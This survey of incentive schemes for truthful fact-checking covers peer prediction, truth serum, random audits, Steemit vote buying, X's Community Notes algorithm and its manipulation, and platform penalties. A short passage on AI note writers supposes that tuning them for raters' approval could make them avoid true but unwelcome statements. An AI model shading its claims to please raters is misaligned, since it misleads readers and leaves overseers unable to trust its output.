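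Peer prediction can score models too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rates a model by how much its answers help an expert predict the answers of other models. A shared cue could also be a problem here, since Zhang and colleagues found that different models' answers were still related after accounting for another model's answer.

### Bayesian truth serum

In Bayesian truth serum, a method Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn rewards for accurate predictions and for answers that prove more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of checkers call a post false, but the average prediction was 20%. Checkers who answered "false" then earn a bonus, while those who answered "true" incur a loss because 70% gave that answer instead of the predicted 80%.

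In theory, this makes honesty the best choice. Someone who finds that a post is false takes this as a sign that others will too, so they expect "false" to be a more common answer than the crowd predicts.

The theory behind truth serum requires a very large number of people to judge each post. At 50 cents a check, even 100 checkers would cost $50 per post, which a platform might accept only for posts that are spreading widely. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that a later version works with small groups, but that checkers who blindly agree with each other earn the highest possible reward. Truth serum also assumes that people already have an opinion, but a fact-checker has to work to form one. Because it pays for sincerity, checkers who believe a hoax can earn as much as those who know better.

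Experiments with peer prediction and truth serums have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which people reported truthfully and one in which participants coordinated on uninformative answers.

### Random audits

A platform with a few trusted fact-checkers can have them examine a random sample of the posts that paid checkers have rated. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues favour, checkers earn a bonus based on the trusted verdict if an audit covers their post and a flat fee otherwise. They must not know in advance which posts the platform will audit. The lowest audit rate that makes checking worthwhile is

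cost of checking / (average audit bonus with checking − average audit bonus without)

Suppose again that 80% of posts are true and checking costs 50 cents. If an audited verdict earns $10 when it is right, a checker with 90% accuracy averages $9 per audit and someone who always answers "true" averages $8. The platform then has to audit half of the posts for the extra $1 to cover the cost of checking. If it instead uses the trusted fact-checker as the partner in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at $10 per point, honest checkers average $2.56 per audit and people who answer without checking average nothing, so auditing 20% of posts is enough.

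Gao and colleagues prove that paying for peer agreement on unaudited posts does not reduce the need for audits under any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. In the example, a checker earns $5 per unaudited post if everyone follows the outlet cue but $2.05 if everyone checks honestly. The platform would have to audit about 63% of posts before honest checking paid better.

Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checking too wasteful at the scale it requires. Gao and colleagues report that it worked over three years in a large university class, where teaching assistants regraded some of the work that students had graded for each other. Whether it is affordable for a platform depends largely on the price of a trusted verdict, although the platform can use one verdict to audit everyone who rated the post. If experts can examine only one post in ten, the platform would have to raise the bonus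 in the example from $10 to about $20 per point. Checkers will also learn to predict the auditors' verdicts, including any biases in them.

Penalties can reduce audits further. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study people who report their own scores, such as students marking an exam they took at home. Anyone can claim a score of up to γ without an audit. For a higher claim r, the audit probability is

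(r − γ)/(r + ξ)

where ξ is the largest fine. With γ = 0.2, a claim of 0.9 requires an audit 78% of the time if liars only forfeit their score, and 37% if they also pay a fine of 1. No rule that makes honesty the best choice and never penalises honest people can improve on this trade-off between audits and overpayment. A platform might use the formula for checkers who claim extra pay for a thorough check, but it assumes that audits never make mistakes.

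### Staked juries

With truth warrants, authors stake money on their own claims. In a staked jury, the jurors who judge a claim also put down a deposit, and those who vote with the minority lose it to the majority.

Suppose three jurors each deposit $10, and a juror outvoted by the other two pays each of them $5. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, an equally careful juror is outvoted 9% of the time and one who tosses a coin 41%. On average, the coin-tosser loses $3.20 more per case than the careful juror, which gives jurors a reason to put in up to $3.20 worth of effort. Careful jurors' gains and losses cancel out, so they also need a fee for that effort.

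Staked juries do not need a trusted expert, but they still pay jurors for agreeing with each other. If all three jurors expect each other to vote along party lines, they can do so without reading the evidence and lose nothing. A juror who finds decisive evidence that the others missed would lose $10 by voting for the truth. Appeals to a larger, better-paid jury could reduce this risk if the final verdict determined who lost a deposit, but they would add to the cost.

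### Finding the lowest payment

The examples so far assume that the platform knows how accurate its checkers are. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that starts without this knowledge. It uses the checkers' reports to estimate how their answers are related, and lowers payments as the estimates improve, while keeping a safety margin in the payments so that honesty remains worthwhile. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so with 100 times as many tasks, the average overpayment per task falls to about a tenth. Han and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

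The payment system relies on checkers thinking only about their current payment. A strategic checker might give misleading answers early on to keep later payments high. The system also relies on the mix of true and false posts staying stable, which is unlikely during an election. Honesty is a checker's best choice only if the other checkers are honest, and a group that follows a shared cue could still defeat the system.

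### Vote trading on Steemit

Steemit, a blockchain-based blogging platform, paid users in cryptocurrency for picking out good posts. Users judged popularity and quality rather than truth, but their behaviour shows what can happen when people earn money for agreeing with others.

Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, analysed the activity of 1.12 million Steemit users from 2016 to 2018. Users who locked up more cryptocurrency had more powerful votes. Each day, the platform divided a pool of money among posts according to their votes. Authors received 75% of a post's earnings and voters shared the other 25%. A voter's share of that 25% was

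(√(B + v) − √B)/√T

where v is the weight of the vote, B is the weight of all earlier votes and T is the final total. If the total is 100, the first vote of weight 1 earns 10% of the voters' money and the last earns 0.5%. Voters therefore did best by guessing early what others would vote for.

To discourage instant voting, Steemit reduced the reward for votes cast in a post's first 30 minutes. Voting still peaked six seconds after publication, too soon for anyone to have read much, and again three seconds after the 30 minutes ended.

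Users also sold their votes. Li and Palanisamy counted a money transfer as a vote purchase if its message contained only a link to the sender's own recent post and the recipient then voted for that post. These purchases made up 16% of the 18 million transfers. One account sold 113,068 votes this way and earned nearly $1 million. Wealthy users also rented out their voting power to suspected bots, and one earned more than $1.5 million from it. The count misses payments in other currencies, so it may be too low.

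Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion* estimates that authors who bought votes earned $29 a week more than those who did not. Users could also vote for their own posts. *A Puff of Steem* (2018) identifies this as a profitable strategy that may make the ranking of posts worse.

In August 2019, Steemit began splitting rewards equally between authors and voters and gave everyone a few free downvotes a day, according to its *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*. Suppose a vote directs $1 to a post and, ignoring timing, the voter receives the voters' entire share. Under the old split, voting for somebody else's post earned 25 cents and voting for one's own earned $1. The new split raised the reward for voting for somebody else's post to 50 cents, which reduced the advantage of self-voting from 75 cents to 50. It also reduced what an author could afford to pay for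 a vote by 25 cents. Downvotes let other users cancel some of the remaining gain.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, found that upvotes by bots and payments to them fell significantly after the change. But human users also upvoted less and wrote fewer posts and comments, and more of them downvoted each other, which suggests retaliation. Users did not significantly change how much voting power they lent to bots. The study attributes these effects to the downvotes, but the new split and a shift of money from less popular posts to more popular ones took effect at the same time, so the data cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

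None of the new rules gave Steemit an independent measure of quality. A bought vote still counted as much as a sincere one unless other users noticed it and downvoted the post.

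## Community Notes: rewarding agreement among volunteer fact-checkers

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X, does not pay its contributors, but like Steemit it rewards them for agreeing with others. Contributors earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the eventual verdicts on other people's notes, and they lose influence if they disagree with those verdicts too often. X, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since announced or introduced similar systems.

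### From draft to published note

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If the note's score is high enough, it appears under the post for everyone to see. X recalculates the scores about every hour, so a note can appear or disappear until its status locks two weeks after it was written.

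Most notes have not been rated either helpful or not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% had not-helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. The method behind it, matrix factorisation, predicts every rating from four parts:

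predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

In symbols, for rater u and note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best predict people's actual ratings, while penalising large values. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so when a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the algorithm mostly attributes their support to that viewpoint. To be published, a note needs a helpfulness (iₙ) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint (fₙ) between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks.

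Suppose the overall average is 0.17, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either 0.5 or −0.5. On one note, 900 raters from the first side vote "helpful" and 100 from the second vote "not helpful". A helpfulness of 0.33 and a viewpoint of 1 for the note fit these ratings exactly, since 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. The note fails, although 90% of raters voted "helpful". A second note that 80% of each side find helpful gets a helpfulness of 0.63 and a viewpoint of 0, so it passes. The penalties would lower these scores slightly. If only one side rates a note, its helpfulness cannot exceed about 0.37 in this example, even if thousands of people vote "helpful".

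The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no support. If k people rate a note, and s is their average support after subtracting the other parts of the formula, then

helpfulness = s × k/(k + 9)

A note with average support of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unresolved notes that met the algorithm's other main conditions. A third had enough average support and needed only more ratings.

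### Standing that depends on agreement

In September 2022 Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact. It rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note eventually reaches and falls when the rating contradicts that status. New contributors had to earn a score of 5 before they could write notes. Twitter later extended the requirement to everyone and said it had raised the quality of notes, in an announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five were judged not helpful.

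Community Notes also uses agreement to decide whose ratings count. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that discards the ratings of anyone whose ratings match the final status of notes less than two thirds of the time.

These rules keep out careless and hostile contributors, but they have the usual weakness of systems that reward agreement. Suppose a contributor gains one point when their rating matches the outcome and loses one when it doesn't. They think a note is wrong but see an 80% chance that it will reach helpful status. Rating it honestly loses 0.6 points on average, rating it helpful gains 0.6, and skipping it leaves their score unchanged. Because contributors choose which notes to rate, they can protect their standing by skipping those where they expect to disagree with the outcome.

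Raters may also be able to pass the two-thirds filter without much thought. In data from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 71% of the notes that received a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026 were judged helpful, so someone who rated a typical selection of notes and called every one helpful would pass.

### Evidence of conformity

In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the 2022 rule had changed how people rate notes. They ran X's published code week by week on the public record of notes and ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to estimate each contributor's position on the viewpoint scale. They then compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The "minority" are raters on the less populated side of the scale.

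| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, among 1,202 existing contributors | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |

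Contributors who had joined before October moved further towards the majority than those who joined afterwards, so newcomers alone do not explain the shift. Minority contributors also shifted their ratings away from controversial topics such as national politics and public health. Over the 12 weeks on either side of the change, the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors.

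Success rates rose for both kinds of topic because Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. But they rose more for uncontroversial topics, by about 9 points in the first 12 weeks and 12 points in the following three months.

Conformity would explain all of this, but so might other events. That autumn, Twitter made notes visible to all American users, the country held midterm elections and Elon Musk bought the company. The new rule applied to every contributor, so there is no comparison group. The estimates of how far minority raters stood from the centre are also imprecise, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their topic comparisons descriptive, and the rest of the evidence deserves similar caution.

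Their mathematical model shows why conformity would matter. A contributor reports a mixture of two things:

rating = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

Here ρ is the weight on honesty, which Alimohammadi and colleagues assume is lower for controversial notes. With ρ = 0.6, someone who privately rates a note 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.9 reports 0.48. They prove that if people behave this way, the algorithm's helpfulness estimates will be wrong for at least some notes, however many ratings it collects. More volunteers would not fix this, because they would also shift their ratings toward the expected consensus.

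### Weighting raters by consistency

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how predictable they are and no longer by whether they agree with the outcome. The platform would first fit the usual formula and measure how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It would then fit the formula again, weighting each person by

1 / (average squared prediction error)

A rater who is typically off by 0.2 would get a weight of 25, and one who is typically off by 0.4 would get 6.25. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority could keep full influence, because the formula already accounts for viewpoint.

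On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method predicted the following week's ratings better than the existing one, with an average error 5.7% lower and a median error 28% lower. Better predictions do not show that the method would select more accurate notes. Predictability is also a doubtful measure of merit, since a partisan who always votes for their own side is very predictable and would gain influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the new weights would make people rate more honestly.

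### Claims that take effort to check

A contributor earns the same credit for rating a note about an obvious hoax as for rating one that requires reading a medical study. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether difficult claims are checked less well as a result. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025, and asked 382 Americans how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check.

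Posts judged easiest to check received a published note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those judged hardest. The gap was wider when Wack and colleagues averaged the judgements for each post. About 1 in 9 easy-to-check claims got a note, but only 1 in 22 claims that were both hard to check and believable, the kind most likely to mislead people.

Volunteers wrote as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but the best note on one of the hardest claims received about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on one of the easiest. "Not helpful" votes did not increase, so Wack and colleagues conclude that raters were avoiding the work rather than disagreeing with the notes. They also had a language model check the posts and found no sign that the harder claims were more often true.

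Laziness is a plausible explanation, but the rating counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Notes get more ratings once they are published, so notes on hard claims may have fewer ratings partly because fewer of them were published. Those notes also cited slightly fewer sources, and raters more often called them incomplete. The two people who judged each post agreed only weakly about its difficulty. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true gap may be larger.

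Wack and colleagues suggest giving contributors more standing for rating notes on difficult claims. For a rough estimate of how much more, suppose a rating earns a point only if the note is published, and an easy note takes one minute to assess while a hard one takes five. At the success rates above, a contributor would earn about 6 points an hour on easy notes and about 0.5 on hard ones, so a hard rating would have to be worth roughly 11 times as much to yield the same hourly total.

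The platform would need to know which claims are hard, and contributors would have an incentive to make claims look harder than they are. The larger reward would still depend on agreement, so contributors would be more tempted to guess the consensus on the posts where independent judgement is most useful. Wack and colleagues also suggest sending believable claims that attract few ratings to professional fact-checkers, which avoids that problem but costs money.

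### Coordinated rating

Some contributors rate strategically to keep a note off a post. Truong and colleagues simulated this by running X's published code on artificial ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Their simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse as on X.

Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm usually failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters voted against every note they found helpful, it published no helpful notes at all. A coordinated group of about 20% of raters could suppress all notes with one political leaning by targeting only those notes, while other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The two-thirds filter removed most of the hostile raters while they were rare but stopped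 working once there were enough of them to shift the consensus it relies on.

The real Community Notes system had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, and 5% of them would be nearly 58,000 people, so a takeover of the whole system is unlikely. A single note is much more vulnerable, because even published notes typically have only about 57 ratings.

During the 2024 British election, five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party, according to the news site Indicator. An unusually high share of those notes disappeared, but it is unclear who ran the accounts or how many notes would have disappeared anyway. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained helpful status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against it, and the note lost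 that status within about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

Manipulators may also want to publish a bad note. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied how well the core formula resists this. Among notes that scored below the median, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% over the publication threshold, or 7.0% under more cautious assumptions. None of the notes that scored low enough for not-helpful status were that vulnerable.

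These figures leave out X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. A note that passes these checks becomes visible to many more raters, who may vote it down.

In response to the study, X added a filter based on random sampling. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, rescores each note from those ratings, and blocks publication if the new score differs too much from the ordinary one. Selvam and colleagues estimate that without the filter, manipulating one vulnerable note would cost about $30, mostly to maintain the accounts. Manipulators cannot choose who is asked, so if X asked 1% of contributors, they would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

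As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only stop a note from appearing, so it can block bad notes that a group promotes but can't restore good notes that a group votes down. In both reported cases, groups voted down good notes.

### Notes that disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had published between November 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, from posts by verified users or those with large followings, and from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

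The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared. Contributors who had usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable to it, while those who had usually disagreed became less so. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings given after publication by contributors who had usually disagreed with the author, helpfulness scores rose, most of all for the notes that had disappeared.

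They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic voting, not poor quality. The reanalysis cannot establish this, since removing a note's opponents would raise the score of a bad note too. A bridging algorithm is supposed to withdraw a note when the other side turns out to dislike it, and early raters may have been unrepresentative. Better evidence is that habitual opponents became more negative even towards notes citing high-quality sources, which suggests that at least some good notes were lost. But the study did not check whether the notes were accurate.

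X now holds a note back for 30 to 60 minutes after it first qualifies, which gives more people time to rate it.

Disappearing and unpublished notes may also discourage the people who write them. Of authors who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, but by late 2024 the figure had fallen to 44%, according to research that Truong and colleagues cite. Authors whose first note is published are much more likely to write another. Volunteers probably find it more rewarding to see their note appear under a popular post than to receive a score.

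### AI note writers

Developers can now connect AI systems that write notes, which human volunteers then rate. R Street Institute, an American think tank, analysed the first seven months of data, from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February, and by March they were writing 12.7% of new notes.

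X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. AI notes also took less of volunteers' time, with 304 ratings per published note compared with 908 for human notes.

The comparison is imperfect because AI accounts can write notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas 17.6% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading. Even if X had published none of those, the success rate for the remaining human notes would be only 10.8%. AI writers may also choose easier posts. But they did better in every main topic R Street Institute examined, including politics, where X published 15.8% of their notes and 5.7% of human notes.

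Pressure to conform affects an AI writer differently than a human one because the AI has no opinion to give up. Its developer can adjust it until raters on both sides approve of its notes. This produces neutral wording and well-known sources, which raters reward. It might also produce notes that avoid true but unwelcome statements, and approval rates would not show whether this was happening.

Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some AI notes corrected jokes. Another accurately reported that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what was discussed there.

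R Street Institute also warns that note writing is concentrated in a small number of accounts. Those 24 accounts wrote 13.9% of all published notes, and X has not disclosed who runs them or which models they use. A slight but consistent bias in a few accounts could therefore affect many notes.

So far, AI writers do not seem to have driven people away. Human volunteers kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout the period. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in published notes, and finds that most of their published notes were on posts for which no human had proposed one. But nobody knows how many notes people would have written without the AI accounts, and seven months is a short time. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford warned in *Threats to the sustainability of Community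 Notes on X* (2025) that AI might reduce participation in a system that already struggled to recruit and keep authors.

Volunteers may increasingly edit and rate notes instead of writing them. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its AI model Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Motivating raters therefore becomes more important. AI can draft as many notes as anyone wants, but each still needs dozens of human ratings, and rating has never earned volunteers much recognition.

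### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule to make better use of the ratings volunteers already provide. It would publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence that was enough to publish earlier notes. The rule compares notes on four measures for each side of the viewpoint scale: strength of support, strength of opposition, number of raters, and number of raters with strong views.

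A new note must do at least as well as five previously published notes on all eight measures, and it is disqualified if any rejected note did as well as it on all eight. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and must still qualify if one more person votes strongly against it. Unlike X's formula, the rule does not require more and more favourable evidence as ratings accumulate, so an extra supportive rating can never count against a note.

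Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The precedent rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of the notes X published and 35,945 that X did not. For notes that both selected, the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X, after allowing for X's processing and holding time. Publishing the rule's choices as well as X's would have increased the number of published notes by 39%.

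To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from randomly sampled contributors that the rule had not used. These contributors rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes that both X and the rule selected. The additional notes are therefore about as good as X's more marginal choices. About a third of the notes that the rule added before their status locked would no longer have qualified on the evidence available when it locked, so X would need to keep checking them.

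More verdicts would also give volunteers more feedback and more chances to earn standing. But Rating Impact would still reward agreement, and the precedents come from ratings by people who may have conformed.

The precedent rule would also make it harder to suppress notes but easier to get chosen notes published. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the existing system, but only 5.6% with the precedent rule. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published under the rule, up from 4.0%. The replay used ratings given under X's current rules, so it cannot show how people would rate notes if they appeared sooner or if manipulators adapted to the new rule.

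## Platform penalties and creator pay in practice

A note under a post on X can reduce the number of people who read the author's posts and take away any money the post would have earned. Platforms can also show everything an account posts to fewer people, stop paying its owner, or remove the account. These penalties apply to real users with real audiences, but researchers can rarely assign them at random, so each study needs another way to estimate what would have happened without the penalty.

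### What a note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. Notes appeared under 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control's views, likes, replies and reposts matched the real post's until the note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the gap between the post and its control over the next 48 hours.

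| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Views fell much less than reposts, so many people still saw the post but fewer passed it on.

Notes have a small effect on total reposts because they arrive late. The average post lost 259 reposts, or 46.1% of the roughly 560 it would otherwise have gained after the note. Without a note, it would have collected 2,234 reposts, about three quarters of them before the point when the note appeared. If notes had appeared when half of the reposts were still to come, and had worked equally well, they would have cut the total by 23%.

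Some of the measured effect could come from other events rather than from the notes. For example, a news report exposing a false claim might both put readers off the post and persuade volunteers to approve the note. To check for this, Slaughter and colleagues repeated the test as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. They also cite a randomised test by X in which notes made individual users 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. The effect on a post's total likes and reposts could be larger, because fewer reposts also mean that fewer people see the post.

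### Facebook's rule for repeat offenders

Meta, which owns Facebook, pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts. When they rate one false, Facebook labels it and shows it to fewer people. A Facebook employee told a journalist in 2020 that two false ratings within 90 days make an account a repeat offender, which can reduce the reach of everything it posts.

The rule is easy to avoid. An account that receives a strike every 91 days never has two at once. If fact-checkers catch one in ten of an account's false posts, it can publish about 20 in 90 days, on average, before receiving a second strike. Group administrators could also cancel a strike by deleting the post, and page and website owners could cancel one by adding a correction. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* recommends counting cancelled strikes as half a strike and extending the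 90-day period to 180 days.

That study used data from 2019 to 2021 to estimate the rule's effect on engagement (likes, comments and shares). Among 138 groups that had shared at least two links rated false within 90 days, engagement per post was typically 31% lower during the penalty period than at other times. Engagement per article was 41% lower for one set of 275 websites and 47% lower for another set of 168. Groups that publicly complained about the penalty had a smaller drop, of 16% in the following month.

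These figures compare the same accounts at different times, with no comparison group of similar accounts that weren't penalised. Some accounts may have attracted fact-checkers while they were unusually popular, and their engagement would have fallen afterwards anyway. But the researchers did not have all of Facebook's fact-checking records, so they probably counted some penalised periods as normal, which would make the effect look smaller.

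The penalty did not clearly change what groups posted. In the 81 groups whose posting was examined, the median fell from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, a difference that may be due to chance, and about 10% of links went to low-credibility sites both before and after the penalty. Total engagement with repeat-offender groups did not trend downward in 2021. Engagement with repeat-offender websites fell from mid-2020, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no such partnership with fact-checkers.

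### Whether corrected users share less misinformation

*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on Facebook's system because the researchers knew which stories fact-checkers had considered but left unchecked. One of the researchers worked for 18 months in the fact-checking unit of Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency, and recorded the stories proposed at its daily meetings. Indicator reports that there were 944 such stories and that the team left some unchecked because it lacked time or could not find definitive evidence.

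Cagé and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in the circulation of fact-checked stories with changes for similar unchecked stories over the same period. They separately compared posts within checked stories. Such a design shows cause and effect if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is plausible when stories went unchecked because the fact-checkers ran out of time. It is less certain when the fact-checkers could not find evidence, since a story that is hard to disprove may also spread differently.

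Fact-checking reduced the circulation of stories by about 8%, and the whole effect came from those rated "False". It also more than doubled the rate at which users deleted posts. Some users may have deleted posts out of embarrassment, but Facebook also offered to restore lost reach if they did so. Users whose posts appeared in checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

Notes on X do not seem to have this lasting effect. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,854 accounts between October 2022 and June 2024. It compared changes in users' posting after a note appeared on one of their posts with changes among users whose posts had a proposed note that never appeared. The two groups' posting had followed similar trends beforehand.

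In the four weeks after a first note, the number of original posts was almost unchanged (−0.1%, with a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points). The researchers used a GPT model to identify misleading posts in the four days before and after the note. Their number rose by 3.8%, with a plausible range from a 0.7% fall to an 8.4% rise. A large drop in misleading posts is therefore unlikely, at least in the first few days.

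The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content before the note wrote 10.2% more posts afterwards. They also wrote an estimated 8.3% more misleading posts over four weeks, though this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The clearest increase, of 11.9%, was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. Users may have moved to subjects that attract fewer volunteer fact-checkers, but the researchers could not test this. They also excluded accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private by the time they collected the data.

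The results may differ because a strike on Facebook threatened the reach of a user's later posts, whereas a note on X mainly affects the post it appears under. Chuai and colleagues also counted only posts that users wrote themselves, so they would have missed any change in retweeting. In the earlier Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, public corrections changed what people retweeted but not what they wrote.

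### Meta's move to notes

In January 2025 Meta announced it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. The fact-checking ended that April, when the first notes appeared. Meta said notes, unlike fact-checks, would not reduce a post's distribution. American users who post falsehoods on Facebook therefore no longer face the penalty that the earlier studies measured.

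Fact-checking continues in other countries, where Indicator reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many contracts until the end of the year, often for much less money. Meta has also softened its public wording about penalties and has never disclosed exactly how it reduces distribution. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

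Meta says that its notes now label twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers used to. But the notes seldom appear on posts that fact-checkers consider worth checking. Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X.

Meta does not seem to lack volunteers for Community Notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta reported more than 1.4 million contributors but only about 50,000 notes, or 0.036 per contributor. Most contributors to any volunteer project do little, and Meta's notes, like X's, have to pass a bridging algorithm.

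### Posts that earn nothing

X pays popular creators, but since October 2023 it has withheld payment for posts corrected by a Community Note. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods*, reported the rule as a response to pressure from the European Union over disinformation. A post keeps its income until volunteers agree on a note, which they seldom do.

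Withholding one post's income is a weak deterrent because the creator loses only what that post would have earned. In the sharing rule, the fine F then equals the gain b. Someone who knows a post is false still expects to keep (1 − d)b, which is positive unless the platform catches every false post.

On X, 20.5% of the posts debunked by AFP had notes, which gives a rough estimate of the detection rate d. The rate may be lower for ordinary falsehoods, since professional fact-checkers pick prominent ones. At 20.5%, a false post that would have earned $100 still earns $79.50 on average. If true and false posts take equal effort, a creator who cares only about money earns more from a falsehood whenever it attracts at least 1.26 times as many paid views as a true post would.

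The real advantage of a falsehood may be greater, because true stories often take longer to produce and a viral falsehood can bring new followers. Those followers raise the creator's income from later posts, and the creator keeps them even if a note appears on the false one. A larger payment for attention makes both advantages more valuable, but the penalty never takes more than the post's own income. Similarly, in Nichols's simulated feed, costly warrants undid less than half of the false sharing that paying for interesting headlines had added.

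### Suspensions for undisclosed AI war videos

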